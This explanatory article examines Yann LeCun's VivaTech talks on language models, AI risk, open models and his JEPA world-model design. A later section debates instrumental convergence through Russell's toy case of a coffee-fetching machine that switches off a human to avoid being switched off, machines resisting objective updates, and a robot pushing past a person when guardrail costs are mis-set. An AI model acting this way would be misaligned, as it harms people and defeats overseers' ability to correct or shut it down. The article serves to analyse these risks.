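# Yann LeCun at VivaTech in Paris, 2023 and 2024: his claims about language models, AI risk and open models

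## The two sessions and the records of them

Yann LeCun is a French computer scientist and one of the founders of deep learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which networks of simple connected units learn from examples. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the press often calls the three "godfathers of AI". He spoke about the kind of AI behind ChatGPT at VivaTech, a yearly technology fair in Paris, in June 2023 and May 2024. He argued that these systems lacked something that even a dog has, and that smarter machines would not want power merely because they were smart. He also told research students to work on something else, and wanted companies to let everyone download their models.

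LeCun earned a doctorate at Sorbonne Université, then joined AT&T Bell Labs in 1988, New York University in 2003 and Facebook (now Meta) in 2013, according to Les Rencontres Économiques' *Yann LECUN*. At Facebook he founded the Fundamental AI Research laboratory, FAIR, while keeping his professorship. At both sessions he was Meta's chief AI scientist, the title he also gave in his September 2023 testimony to a US Senate committee (*Testimony of Yann LeCun*, 2023). Despite his title, he did not run Meta's work on language models. Early in 2023 Meta set up a product division for generative AI, moved 60 or 70 people into it from FAIR, and left FAIR to look for whatever comes after language models, which was LeCun's own work. His criticism of language models therefore applied to another department's product, while his praise for open models supported his employer's strategy.

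VivaTech began in 2016 and is half trade show, half conference. Startups and large companies take stands in the exhibition halls at Porte de Versailles, while politicians and executives talk on the stages. The Innovator's *Key Takeaways From Viva Technology 2023* (2023) put attendance that year at over 150,000. Fortune (2026) gave a figure of 180,000 for 2026 and called the fair Europe's largest startup and tech conference. VivaTech's press kit (2024) listed LeCun among the leading speakers and Meta among the partners. The trade days cater to founders, investors and managers, and LeCun pitched his remarks to them, using examples of dishwashers, hammers and teenage drivers rather than the equations in his papers.

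### Language models and open models

ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a neural network that predicts text. Its developers split a huge body of writing into tokens, pieces about as long as a short word. In training, the network takes in a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then slightly adjusts the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. It repeats this over the whole body of text. LeCun said in 2024 that this is typically 10 to 20 trillion tokens, which he estimated would take a person 100,000 years to read.

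The trained model writes an answer by picking a likely next token, adding it to the text, and repeating the process with the longer text. Engineers call this loop autoregressive, and LeCun told the 2024 audience that the word should really be part of the models' name. Developers usually train the model further on examples of good answers, so that it behaves like an assistant rather than just predicting the text of web pages.

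Training produces a file of parameters. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model or fine-tune it, which means training it a little more for a new language or task. OpenAI keeps the parameters of its main models private and sells access to the models. A company that publishes the file has released an open model. LeCun calls such models "open source", a looser use of the term than programmers are used to, because the company may still hold back the training data and code.

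Meta began releasing its language models more openly between LeCun's two appearances. In June 2023, Kahn (2023) reported in *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers 'preposterous'* that Meta had released LLaMA only to selected researchers for non-commercial work, that the whole model had quickly leaked online, and that two US senators had written to ask whether the release was irresponsible. By May 2024, Meta was offering LLaMA's successor, Llama 3, for general download.

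### The panel of June 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the following spring much of the public debate was about whether AI might lead to catastrophe. In March 2023, 1,100 prominent technologists and researchers called for a six-month pause in developing powerful AI systems, according to *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023). Hinton resigned from Google to speak openly about the dangers, and Bengio said that he felt "lost". In May, the heads of leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Royal Australian Air Force summarised it as a warning about super-intelligent AI. In the week of VivaTech, 42% of 119 chief executives polled at a Yale summit said that AI had the potential to destroy humanity within five to ten years.

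LeCun spoke on the fair's opening day, Wednesday 14 June, on a panel with the economist Jacques Attali. The European Parliament passed its draft of the AI Act the same day. Business Insider's *Chatbots like ChatGPT aren't as smart as dogs or cats yet* (2023) has the fullest set of LeCun's remarks. He said that language models do not understand the reality underneath the words because they learn purely from text, and most of what people know has nothing to do with language. He said an AI system could pass the American bar exam but still not load a dishwasher, which a ten-year-old can learn to do in ten minutes. Meta was therefore trying to train AI on video, which is harder. Neowin's *Generative AI still not as intelligent as a dog* adds that he expected AI to surpass human intelligence someday and did not think people should see that as a threat.

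The two articles are not independent accounts, because both took the remarks from a single report by the broadcaster CNBC. They include only the sentences from the panel that CNBC chose to quote, some with ellipses in the middle, and Business Insider left out Attali's side of the conversation altogether. Readers can't tell from these articles what question LeCun was answering, or whether he qualified the point a moment later.

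Business Insider's headline ranked chatbots below dogs and cats, but LeCun's quoted claim was slightly different. He said that "we are missing something really big" on the way to human-level intelligence and even to dog intelligence. A system with that gap could still beat most lawyers at a written exam, and the headline's overall ranking leaves out this contrast, which LeCun was drawing.

LeCun had also talked to reporters the day before, and later accounts treated the two occasions as one. On Tuesday 13 June, Meta held an event in Paris to show its AI research to the press. Kahn, who was there, heard him call the idea that people might stumble into an uncontrollable superintelligence "just preposterous". Taylor quotes a stronger phrase, "preposterously ridiculous", from a press event in Paris that Tuesday, and Digital Trends' *AI 'godfather' says fears of existential threat are overblown*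 says LeCun was speaking to the BBC at Meta's event.

The phrase probably became associated with the VivaTech panel because of how articles presented it. Business Insider correctly credited it to the BBC but printed it directly under the panel quotations. Kahn's article has a photograph of LeCun at VivaTech on 14 June, with the "preposterous" remark in the caption. A month later, *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023), on the AI Now Institute's site, credited the phrase to an interview with *MIT Technology Review*. The two credits could both be right, since several reporters can hear the same remark at a press event, and neither places it on the panel. The Tuesday event is the best-supported source of the phrase.

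According to Taylor, LeCun also called fears of an AI takeover "a projection of human nature on machines" that Tuesday, pointed out that an AI would run in a data centre with an off switch, and objected to keeping research under lock and key. Kahn heard him predict the same day that developers would almost completely abandon LLMs within a few years.

Some accounts have him calling fears of doom "premature", but Kahn, Taylor and Business Insider do not use the word. The closest remark they report, also from the Tuesday, is that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. "Premature" is a fair paraphrase of that, but it is weaker than calling the fears preposterous, as he did, because it allows that they may yet come true.

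### The interview of May 2024

The second session, titled "Open Science", took place on one of the fair's three trade days, 22 to 24 May 2024. It was a one-to-one interview scheduled for 35 minutes that ran for about 43. The host warmed up the audience by asking who was for open source and who was for closed, and nobody spoke up for closed. Neither the host nor LeCun named the interviewer.

The interviewer first asked about the nature of intelligence, and LeCun answered by describing the history of the field. In the 1950s, some researchers explored the idea that intelligence might emerge from connecting many simple elements, which they called self-organisation. The field then turned to algorithms and expert systems. LeCun said learning won in the end because nobody can write a program by hand that recognises images, but a system can learn to do it from examples. He thought this was humbling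 for engineers.

LeCun then described AI research as a highway towards human-level intelligence, with exits to technologies that are useful but lead no further, and said LLMs were one of those exits. He gave his advice to students next, and then compared AI with cats, having used a dog for the comparison the year before.

He then described what he would build instead. LLMs learn by filling in missing text, and he and his colleagues had spent ten years trying to teach networks how the physical world works by having them fill in missing video. This largely failed because most of the detail in a video is unpredictable. Results improved when they had the network predict an abstract summary of the missing part instead of the picture itself. LeCun calls this design a joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. If the system also predicted what the world would be like after a given action,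 it could compare possible actions and plan. He expected the whole programme to take five to ten years. He also said that in perhaps five years, which would be 2029, "nobody in their right mind would use LLMs".

Midway through the interview, the interviewer asked why LeCun disagreed with Hinton and Bengio about the dangers of AI. In LeCun's view, Hinton had come to believe that LLMs have subjective experience, a belief LeCun rejects, and neither man trusted society's institutions to make good use of a new technology. LeCun then explained how he would design smarter machines to be safe. They went on to discuss the race between companies, misuse, Meta's reasons for releasing its models, and the secrecy he saw spreading through the industry's laboratories. When asked how people used Llama, he took a photograph of the interviewer with Meta's camera glasses.

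The last ten minutes were about China and Europe. He said bluntly that low academic salaries had long put the best French students off doctorates, and that around 2010 they went into finance. He had left for the United States after his doctorate in 1987, intending to return, but stayed for the resources Bell Labs gave him. He said that industrial laboratories such as FAIR's Paris branch, which he opened in 2015, had since made research a worthwhile career, and that Paris had 600 AI startups.

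This session is much better documented than the panel. There is a video with an automatic transcript, so anyone can see which question a remark answers. Some errors in the transcript are obvious, such as "cell-driving cars", but others could mislead. Where the text has people trying to "disseminate this information" with LLMs, LeCun must have said "disinformation", and the laboratories that "climb up" surely clam up. The transcript also gives 1.2 million downloads of Llama 3 in its first week and 170 million in about four weeks. The larger figure is surprising, but LeCun repeats it in his next remark, so it is not a transcription error, whether or not it is correct.

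A weakness of the format was that nobody on stage held the opposing view. The interviewer did challenge LeCun on the profit motive, cybersecurity and some scientists' doubts that guardrails would hold, but usually asked only one question before moving on. LeCun also made several contestable claims about evidence without having to say where the evidence came from.

The press reported his advice to students imprecisely, even though a video was available to check. A much-quoted version begins "If you are a student interested in building the next generation of AI systems". The Decoder presents that as something LeCun wrote. Analytics India Magazine's *Yann LeCun Advices Students Getting Into AI Space* has him saying it at the conference, but names the social network X as its source. On stage, he instead said that he tells PhD students who want to do research on the next generation of systems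 "do not work on LLM", because the work is now done by "product divisions in large companies". VentureBeat, reporting on the day, quoted him as saying only "large companies". The spoken advice is narrower than the much-quoted version because it concerns where a doctoral student can still contribute. When people on X objected, LeCun replied that he was in effect inviting them to compete with him.

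His tone differed more in an interview he gave the *Financial Times* that same week. VentureBeat quotes him telling the newspaper that LLMs "cannot reason in any reasonable definition of the term". At VivaTech he listed the same four shortcomings, in understanding the physical world, memory, reasoning and planning, but allowed that LLMs might manage these things in a superficial, approximate way, which is easier to defend. His hope for "a new Renaissance" comes from neither stage session but from a CNN interview he gave at VivaTech, the subject of The Brand Berries' *Meta And Amazon Bosses Make The Case For AI Optimism*.

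LeCun returned to VivaTech on 17 June 2026 for an interview of about 25 minutes with Steven Levy, editor-at-large of *Wired*. ActuIA (2026) listed it under the title "Beyond Language Models". LeCun had left Meta at the end of 2025 and spoke as executive chairman of AMI Labs. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) also lists him in that post. AMI Labs, a Paris startup with just over $1 billion in seed funding, is based on his claim that language models are not enough.

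## Observed abilities: are language models less capable than a dog?

LeCun first backed that claim with everyday observations. On the 2023 panel, he said that AI could pass the bar exam but not load a dishwasher. He also cited research on infants, in which five-month-olds are not surprised by an object floating in mid-air, but nine-month-olds are, because they have learned that things fall. In the 2024 interview, *Open Science*, he asked why any teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice when no machine can, and why no household robot could clear the dinner table. He used the example of the teenage driver again in Seoul in October 2026, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese report that took his remarks from the *Korea Herald*.

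Clearing a table tests whether a machine can do a task, however long its training took, while driving after 20 hours of practice tests how quickly it learns a new one. Since 2024, machines have improved a great deal at performing tasks but have shown much less progress in learning them quickly.

### What "less smart than a dog" can mean

LeCun told the 2024 audience that intelligence is "not a linear scale" but "a collection of skills and a capacity to acquire new skills quickly". By that definition, one can compare a chatbot with a dog on a particular skill, or on how fast each learns a new one, but cannot rank the chatbot below the dog overall. LeCun made a narrower comparison of this kind a minute later, saying that "for that kind of understanding", meaning of the physical world, AI systems were far inferior to a cat, a parrot or even a rat. He still considered them useful, and compared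 them to a hammer, which is useful without being as smart as a cat.

His examples fit the comparison badly, though. Dogs don't clear tables, load dishwashers or drive, so a machine that can't do these things falls short of people, but this shows little about how it compares with dogs. A
 better comparison would test what dogs do well, such as crossing a cluttered room or catching a ball. LeCun assumes that people and dogs share an understanding of the physical world, and that this understanding is the hard part to build. According to the notes to *EP20* (2025), a podcast episode with him, he thinks dog-level intelligence is a harder problem than human-level intelligence. He may be right, but a list of things robots can't do wouldn't show that he is.

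He also moves between language models and AI in general. In 2024 he used the teenage driver as evidence against language models, but the teenager outperforms every machine, including self-driving systems that have little to do with chatbots. The example therefore showed a weakness of the whole field.

### The physical world

LeCun said that LLMs lack four abilities or have them only superficially. The first was understanding the physical world, by which he means being able to predict roughly what will happen next. In a July 2026 interview covered by The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he said that someone who drops a bottle knows it will fall and perhaps splash, but nobody can predict every droplet.

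Driving has changed most. LeCun said in May 2024 that "we still don't have" self-driving cars. That was already too strong, since Waymo was carrying passengers in driverless cars in Phoenix and San Francisco. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week. In Waymo's own analysis of over 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

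LeCun's wording has become more careful over the same period. In January 2025, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he said there were no completely autonomous consumer cars, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Debating Technology* (2025). By July 2026 he was saying there were no "Level 5" cars, meaning cars that can drive anywhere a person could. That is true. In November, for example, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that most new drivers would have understood were holding back traffic.

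So machines now drive well within limits, but nobody has shown one that learns to do so in 20 hours. The teenager has a head start, however, and LeCun supplied the figures for it at Davos. A language model trains on up to 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, or roughly 10^14 bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the eyes send the brain about two million bytes a second:

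16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 bytes ≈ 10^14 bytes.

LeCun concluded that text alone will never produce human-level AI. The calculation compares raw data, and he has acknowledged that much of what the eyes send is repetitive. By the same calculation, a 17-year-old starts driving lessons with several times as much visual experience as that small child, so the 20 hours of lessons are the last stage of a long training.

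LeCun would agree, because he wants machines to learn in the same order. In June 2025 Assran, LeCun and colleagues published a test of V-JEPA 2, a video model of the design LeCun favours. They trained it on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of recordings from robots. It could then plan the movements of robot arms that picked up and placed objects in laboratories it had not seen. The robot recordings are close in length to a course of driving lessons, but the internet video is about 60 times as long as a four-year-old's waking life, and moving a cup is much easier than driving.

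Robots have improved too. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, the latest in a line of robot models that began as an extension of its Gemini language model. In a proof of concept, a humanoid robot running the company's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. A production line is much more orderly than a kitchen after dinner, and the success rate doesn't show how much practice the robot needed, but the robot did handle real objects reliably.

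The same month, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis published a more direct test of LeCun's claim, *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* It gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid and set them ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) quotes LeCun as saying in July that LLMs are "completely useless, essentially" on real signals, such as video or industrial sensors. A simulator is simpler than the real world, and a robot that fails about four times in ten would be too unreliable for home use, but Astra was far from useless in this test.

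Researchers have also given machines the floating-object test. Psychologists show a baby a possible event and an impossible one, and treat a longer look as a sign of surprise. With a video model, researchers can measure how far each event departs from the model's prediction. Garrido and colleagues, again including LeCun, did this in early 2025 in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*. An earlier V-JEPA model picked out the impossible video in 98% of pairs on one standard test. Language models that accept video and models that predict every pixel did little better than guessing.

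That supports LeCun on both counts, but Bordes and colleagues published a harder version of the test, IntPhys 2, in June 2025. Most models scored around 50% on it, the same as guessing, while people were almost always right. LeCun said in July 2026 that AMI Labs' video models already detect when something impossible happens on screen. The 2025 results make that believable for simple scenes. They don't show how the language models of late 2026 would do, because the ones Garrido and colleagues tested are several generations old.

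### Memory, reasoning and planning

Of LeCun's four points, the one about lasting memory, by which he means keeping what one has learned, has held up best. An LLM's parameters stay fixed once training ends, and the model retains nothing from a conversation after it is over. Companies work around this by having the system save notes and adding them to the model's input next time. This helps in practice, but it is more like keeping a diary than learning. LeCun had this kind of thing in mind when he allowed that LLMs could manage some abilities superficially.

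LeCun argued that LLMs are limited in their reasoning because they do the same amount of computation for every token they produce. If a model has to answer yes or no straight away, it does as much computation for a hard question as for an easy one. He made this argument while still at Meta, in a conversation summarised in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, and added that LLMs cannot think at length about a difficult problem the way people can.

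Developers had a remedy by September 2024, four months after the VivaTech interview. They trained models to write out long working before they answer, so that a harder problem gets more tokens and therefore more computation. This has turned out to be very productive, as the mathematics below shows, although LeCun at Davos dismissed such additions as attempts to "bolt some warts on" the models.

LeCun uses "planning" to mean predicting the results of possible actions and choosing among them. In April 2026 he said that almost none of the systems then sold as agents could predict the outcome of their actions, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). The best evidence on long tasks comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks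 that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In November 2026 METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks, with the horizon doubling about every 3.6 months.

Completing a 27-hour software task requires some way of ordering the steps and keeping track of them. METR's figures are therefore strong evidence against the claim that LLMs cannot plan, at least in digital work. They are weaker evidence against LeCun's idea of how planning ought to work, because a programming agent can run its code, read the error and try again, and a bad step does little harm. Someone carrying plates has to predict correctly the first time. METR's figure is also for tasks with checkable answers, and it requires success only half the time, which is a low standard of reliability.

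### "Geniuses" in mathematics and code

LeCun made a real concession about LLMs at VivaTech in June 2026, two years after telling the *Financial Times* that they cannot reason by any reasonable definition. He said they were superhuman at translation and some kinds of programming, though not at designing a whole software system. He also called them "geniuses" in mathematics and code, because reasoning in those two areas consists of manipulating symbols.

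Earlier in the same interview he said that LLMs spread knowledge but are "not yet a way to generate new knowledge". His comparison of LLMs with the printing press depended on this claim, because restricting LLMs looks like banning books if they only give people access to what humanity already knows.

The remark was out of date when he made it. A month before, an OpenAI model had solved a problem that Paul Erdős posed 80 years earlier. In The Washington Post, the Princeton mathematician Noga Alon called the solution "spectacular", and OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said that a general model, not one specially trained for mathematics, had produced it without human input.

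LeCun had some reason to be wary of such announcements. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but it had found solutions that were already in the literature. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that tracks the problems, objected, and LeCun joined in the mockery (Ha, 2025, *OpenAI’s ‘embarrassing’ math*). Seven months later, Bloom praised a genuine result.

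In August OpenAI published ten further results and put the cost of each at under $2,000, though Willison (2026) pointed out that it did not say how many problems it had spent that much on without success. In October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, so the model solved or made progress on about one in eleven.

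On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the pattern of the prime numbers, and many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians ran it through several checkers the next day and found it valid, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). Eliezer Yudkowsky noted, in a post quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that a week earlier forecasters had expected a proof in about 2035. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson titled his post *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026),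 using a dismissive name for language models from 2021.

One defence of LeCun's remark about new knowledge is that people did the important part of this work. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argued that the AI could not have proved the Riemann Hypothesis alone, because Alpöge had guided it for months. That is a fair description of the Riemann proof, but it does not fit the Erdős solution or the October results that came from a single prompt.

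De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should give people insight they can share, and that the AI proofs give none. Mathematicians have good reason to want that insight, but the results are just as new without it. Nobody knew whether the Riemann hypothesis was true until November.

LeCun's other remark, about symbols, has held up much better. He made it five months before the Riemann proof, which is almost purely symbol manipulation. In Seoul in October he made the same point in terms of prediction, saying that LLMs do well at programming and mathematics because the sequences there are predictable, while most of what happens in the world is not. This explains why today's systems can settle famous conjectures but still handle roadworks badly. It is also a much narrower claim than the one he made in 2024, when he said LLMs could not properly reason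 or plan at all.

### The off-ramp and the advice to students

LeCun's description of LLMs as an "off-ramp" implies that further progress with them, however useful, brings nobody closer to human-level intelligence. Robots that run on descendants of language models seem to count against this, because they suggest that work on LLMs can contribute to that goal after all. LeCun softened his claim in June 2026, when he said that building up LLMs was perhaps one way to reach the new kind of system, but a slow one that AMI Labs meant to leapfrog. He still called it "just false" that the limits of LLMs would stretch to cover everything people do.

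LeCun advised doctoral students not to work on LLMs because he thought they would not lead to human-level AI. "There's nothing you can bring to that table", he said on stage. He said students should instead work on systems that lift the limitations of LLMs.

LeCun gave a milder reason in his post on X, saying that LLMs are useful but big companies already put enough effort into them, according to The Decoder's *Meta's LeCun says students interested in next-gen AI shouldn't bother with LLMs*. Analytics India Magazine combined the opening of the post with the reason he gave on stage and, like VentureBeat, left out the words "product divisions".

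On stage, LeCun told researchers that work on LLMs had become product work. The short version left this out, so it read as an executive of a large company telling students to leave the field to large companies. VentureBeat reported that some people on X suspected him of trying to stifle competition, and one wrote that being told not to compete made them want to. Others objected that the uses of LLMs were "barely tapped", and that there was still plenty to learn about prompting, accessibility and how users get round a model's restrictions. Several asked what he meant by next-generation AI. LeCun said "the more the merrier" when he invited people to compete with him, explaining that he worked on such systems himself.

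The suspicion was weak, since Meta was giving its language models away and LeCun was recruiting for a rival approach. The objection about uses was stronger. LeCun was right that students cannot train the largest models, and the proofs of 2026 support him because they came from models that belong to large companies. But a researcher can contribute by using or studying a model that someone else trained. Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at LeCun's university, and Alpöge announced a stronger result than OpenAI's on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. They had been working with AI models, and Scientific American described a dispute over credit that was partly about whether OpenAI had used their prompt. LeCun has not changed his mind. He gave researchers the same advice in a 2025 talk in Paris, according to Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*.

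### The five-year forecast

In the 2024 interview, LeCun predicted that people would give up LLMs in perhaps five years, which would be May 2029. He expected systems that plan towards objectives to have replaced them by then.

He repeated the claim at Davos in January 2025 with two changes. He gave LLMs a shelf life of three to five years, ending between 2028 and 2030. He also said that within five years nobody in their right mind would use them, "at least not as kind of the central component" of an AI system. The World Economic Forum's transcript garbles that qualification. The qualification matters because an assistant could still use a language model to talk to people while something else did the planning. Later in the session, however, he dropped it and said that LLMs would not be with us in five years.

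In April 2025 he told *Newsweek* that LLMs would be largely obsolete within five years, as reprinted in *Yann LeCun on JEPA* (2025). Because he again said "five years", the implied date moved from 2029 to 2030. He also said the timetable for a better kind of system depended on his colleagues getting their approach to work within three to five years.

In 2026 LeCun seems to have stopped making the forecast in his talks. He did not repeat it at VivaTech in June, where he said that there was nothing wrong with LLMs and that he used them himself. The Next Web's account of his July interview with Bloomberg's Tom Mackenzie doesn't include a date for the end of LLMs either. At Brown in April, he said that within five years, at the very best, researchers might be convinced that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence, without having reached it. While at Meta, he had thought human-level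 AI was possible in five to ten years.

Half of the original five years has passed, and people are using LLMs more. In France, a third of users have made generative AI part of their daily habits, according to a 2026 survey cited in *From language models to world models* by CNIL, the country's data protection authority. LeCun's VivaTech forecast will very probably fail. The Davos version, in which language models survive as one part of a larger system, could still come true, but only if his research or someone else's produces the rest of that system by 2030.

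## Arguments from design: would smarter machines seek power, and can they be made safe?

On the 2023 panel, LeCun also said that science fiction had spread the fear that robots smarter than people would want to take over, and that "there is no correlation between being smart and wanting to take over". *Artificial intelligence is not yet as smart as a dog* (2023), a repost of CNBC's report, quotes the remark. He expected everyone to have AI assistants that worked like a staff and were smarter than their boss. ZDNET's *LLMs aren't even as smart as dogs, says Meta's AI chief scientist* also quotes his condition that such systems be "controllable and basically subservient to humans". He gave a similar picture in his 2026 conversation with Manyika, comparing future AI systems to research assistants who may be better scientists than their boss but still take their topics from the boss.

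Nobody has built such a machine, so tests of current models can't settle whether he is right. His case depends on how people would design one.

### Wanting power and having a use for it

LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador made the argument at more length in 2019, in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*. They wrote that intelligence is a means of reaching goals and does not supply the goals. Animals want to survive because evolution selected for it, and people link intelligence with dominance because the two went together among our primate ancestors, but AI has no such history. They also pointed out that orangutans are clever but mostly solitary, and that female Asian elephants cooperate without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight over mates.

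These examples are fair evidence that a clever animal need not be domineering, but many people who worry about AI already accept this. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to spread the worry, argues that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal.

They object that a machine can have a use for power even when power is not its ultimate goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom later named it instrumental convergence. Money, computing power and staying switched on help with nearly any goal, so systems with very different goals may all seek them.

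Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, put the objection to LeCun in a 2019 Facebook thread, reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell described a toy problem in which a machine is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human may switch the machine off, and the machine has a button that switches off the human. If the chance of being switched off is p, the machine gets the coffee with probability 1 − p when it leaves the human alone, and with certainty when it presses the button. If pressing the button carries no penalty, it is the best choice whenever p is above zero, even though nobody gave the machine hatred or a survival instinct.

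LeCun replied that this would matter only if people clever enough to build superintelligent machines gave them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He compared it to worrying that cars might be built without brakes, which nobody would be stupid enough to do. He said designers would put safeguards into the objective and add more as problems appeared. If the safeguards failed, he argued, the machine would have no reason to stay on once it had delivered the coffee, people could physically attack it, and a second AI built only to stop it would win because specialised machines beat general ones.

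LeCun accepted Russell's logic but changed the objective. If the objective penalises harming the human heavily enough, pressing the button is no longer the best choice. But safety then depends on getting the safeguards right, and Russell cited the example of LeCun's own employer, Facebook, which had maximised clicks, found that this was the wrong objective, and stopped. LeCun thought this showed the system working, because nobody can foresee every effect of an objective, so people must be able to update it.

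However, a machine that pursues its current objective has the same reason to resist an update as to resist being switched off, unless that objective makes it accept changes. LeCun answered that people can rewrite a machine's firmware directly, which they can't do with each other, but this is true only as long as the machine can't stop them.

Bengio, who moderated the thread, suspected that the two sides differed over acceptable risk. LeCun and Zador seemed satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, and Russell did not. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner complained on his site, turntrout, that everyone had missed the real question, which was how likely it is that seeking power is the best strategy, or that a machine learns to seek it. This criticism of both sides is fair, because Russell showed that pressing the button can be the best choice and LeCun showed that it need not be,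 but neither showed how often it would be.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell doubts that intelligence works this way. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), she says that a person sent for coffee doesn't start accumulating the world's resources. That is true, but such a person also cares about other people, the law and getting home on time. Her example suggests that safeguards can work, as LeCun argued, but it gives no reason to think a machine would be safe without them.

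### The design LeCun proposes

LeCun's safeguards are part of a design he calls objective-driven AI, which he outlined at VivaTech in 2024. *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), the slides from a Harvard lecture two months earlier, describes it in more detail.

The system first has to learn how the world behaves, mostly from video. LeCun had found that video is too unpredictable for a system to predict in full detail. A language model can give every possible next token a probability because its list of tokens is finite, but nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next video frame. At VivaTech in 2026, LeCun used the example of a camera panning across the hall. No system could predict the face of each person about to come into view.

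A JEPA, which predicts a summary instead, learns in four steps:

1. A network called an encoder turns a video with parts missing into a list of numbers, the summary.
2. An encoder also summarises the complete video.
3. A predictor estimates the complete video's summary from the incomplete one.
4. Training adjusts the networks to reduce the difference between the predicted summary and the actual one.

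The summary can leave out whatever the system can't predict. LeCun and Manyika compare this to the ideal gas law, which predicts a gas's pressure without using the positions of its molecules.

Training can also appear to succeed when the system has learned nothing. If the encoders give every video the same summary, the prediction is always perfect. Researchers call this collapse. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) guards against it by making the second encoder a slow-moving average of the first, and by not letting the training step adjust it directly to make prediction easier. VICReg, a method LeCun helped develop, instead adds a penalty when summaries vary too little across inputs.

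To turn this into a world model, researchers add actions. Given a summary of the present state and a possible action, the model predicts the next state, and by repeating this it can simulate a whole plan. The system then searches for the plan with the lowest total cost:

total cost = task cost of the final state + guardrail costs of all the states along the way

The task cost measures how far the plan ends from the goal, and the guardrail costs measure harm. The system can carry out the first part of the best plan, observe its surroundings again and replan, which engineers call model predictive control. For long tasks, LeCun wants several levels of planning. In his example of a trip from his New York office to Paris, the top-level plan includes reaching the airport, and a lower-level plan covers how to get a taxi.

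Parts of this now work. Assran and colleagues tested robot arms that planned their movements towards a picture of the desired result. According to the survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), this took about 16 seconds per action, compared with about four minutes for a comparable system that generated pixels. Sixteen seconds is still slow for a robot working around people.

In October 2026 a team at Meta described a much larger version in *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on 15,022 hours of video from 12 types of robot, and ran more than 50,000 planning trials on real and simulated robots. As they used more computing power, prediction error fell predictably and planning improved. In object-handling tasks, only models with at least 2 billion parameters kept the gripper closed after grasping, while smaller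 ones often dropped the object.

These results support LeCun's claim that such a system can learn to plan. They don't test his claim about safety, because RoboJEPA's planner has no guardrail objective. It minimises only the distance between the predicted final state and the goal picture.

### The robot and the coffee machine

LeCun gave his own coffee robot example at VivaTech in 2024, in *Open Science*. Someone tells a robot to fetch coffee as fast as it can, and a person is standing in front of it. LeCun said that without guardrails, the robot would kill the person to get to the coffee. He called that ridiculous, because designers would of course tell it not to hurt anyone.

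Suppose that pushing past the person takes 10 seconds, that going round takes 15 and is harmless, and that each second adds one penalty point. The guardrail adds a harm penalty multiplied by the predicted chance of harm.

| Predicted chance of harm from pushing | Harm penalty | Cost of pushing | Cost of going round | The robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 10 + 50 = 60 | 15 | Goes round |
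| 0.01 | 100 | 10 + 1 = 11 | 15 | Pushes |
| 0.5 | 8 | 10 + 4 = 14 | 15 | Pushes |

If the true chance of harm is 0.5, the robot in the second row pushes because its world model is wrong. In the third row, the prediction is right, but the designers set the penalty too low. The robot follows its objective perfectly in all three cases. When LeCun says that objective-driven systems "cannot deviate" from their objectives, he is right about the optimiser, but this doesn't make the robot safe.

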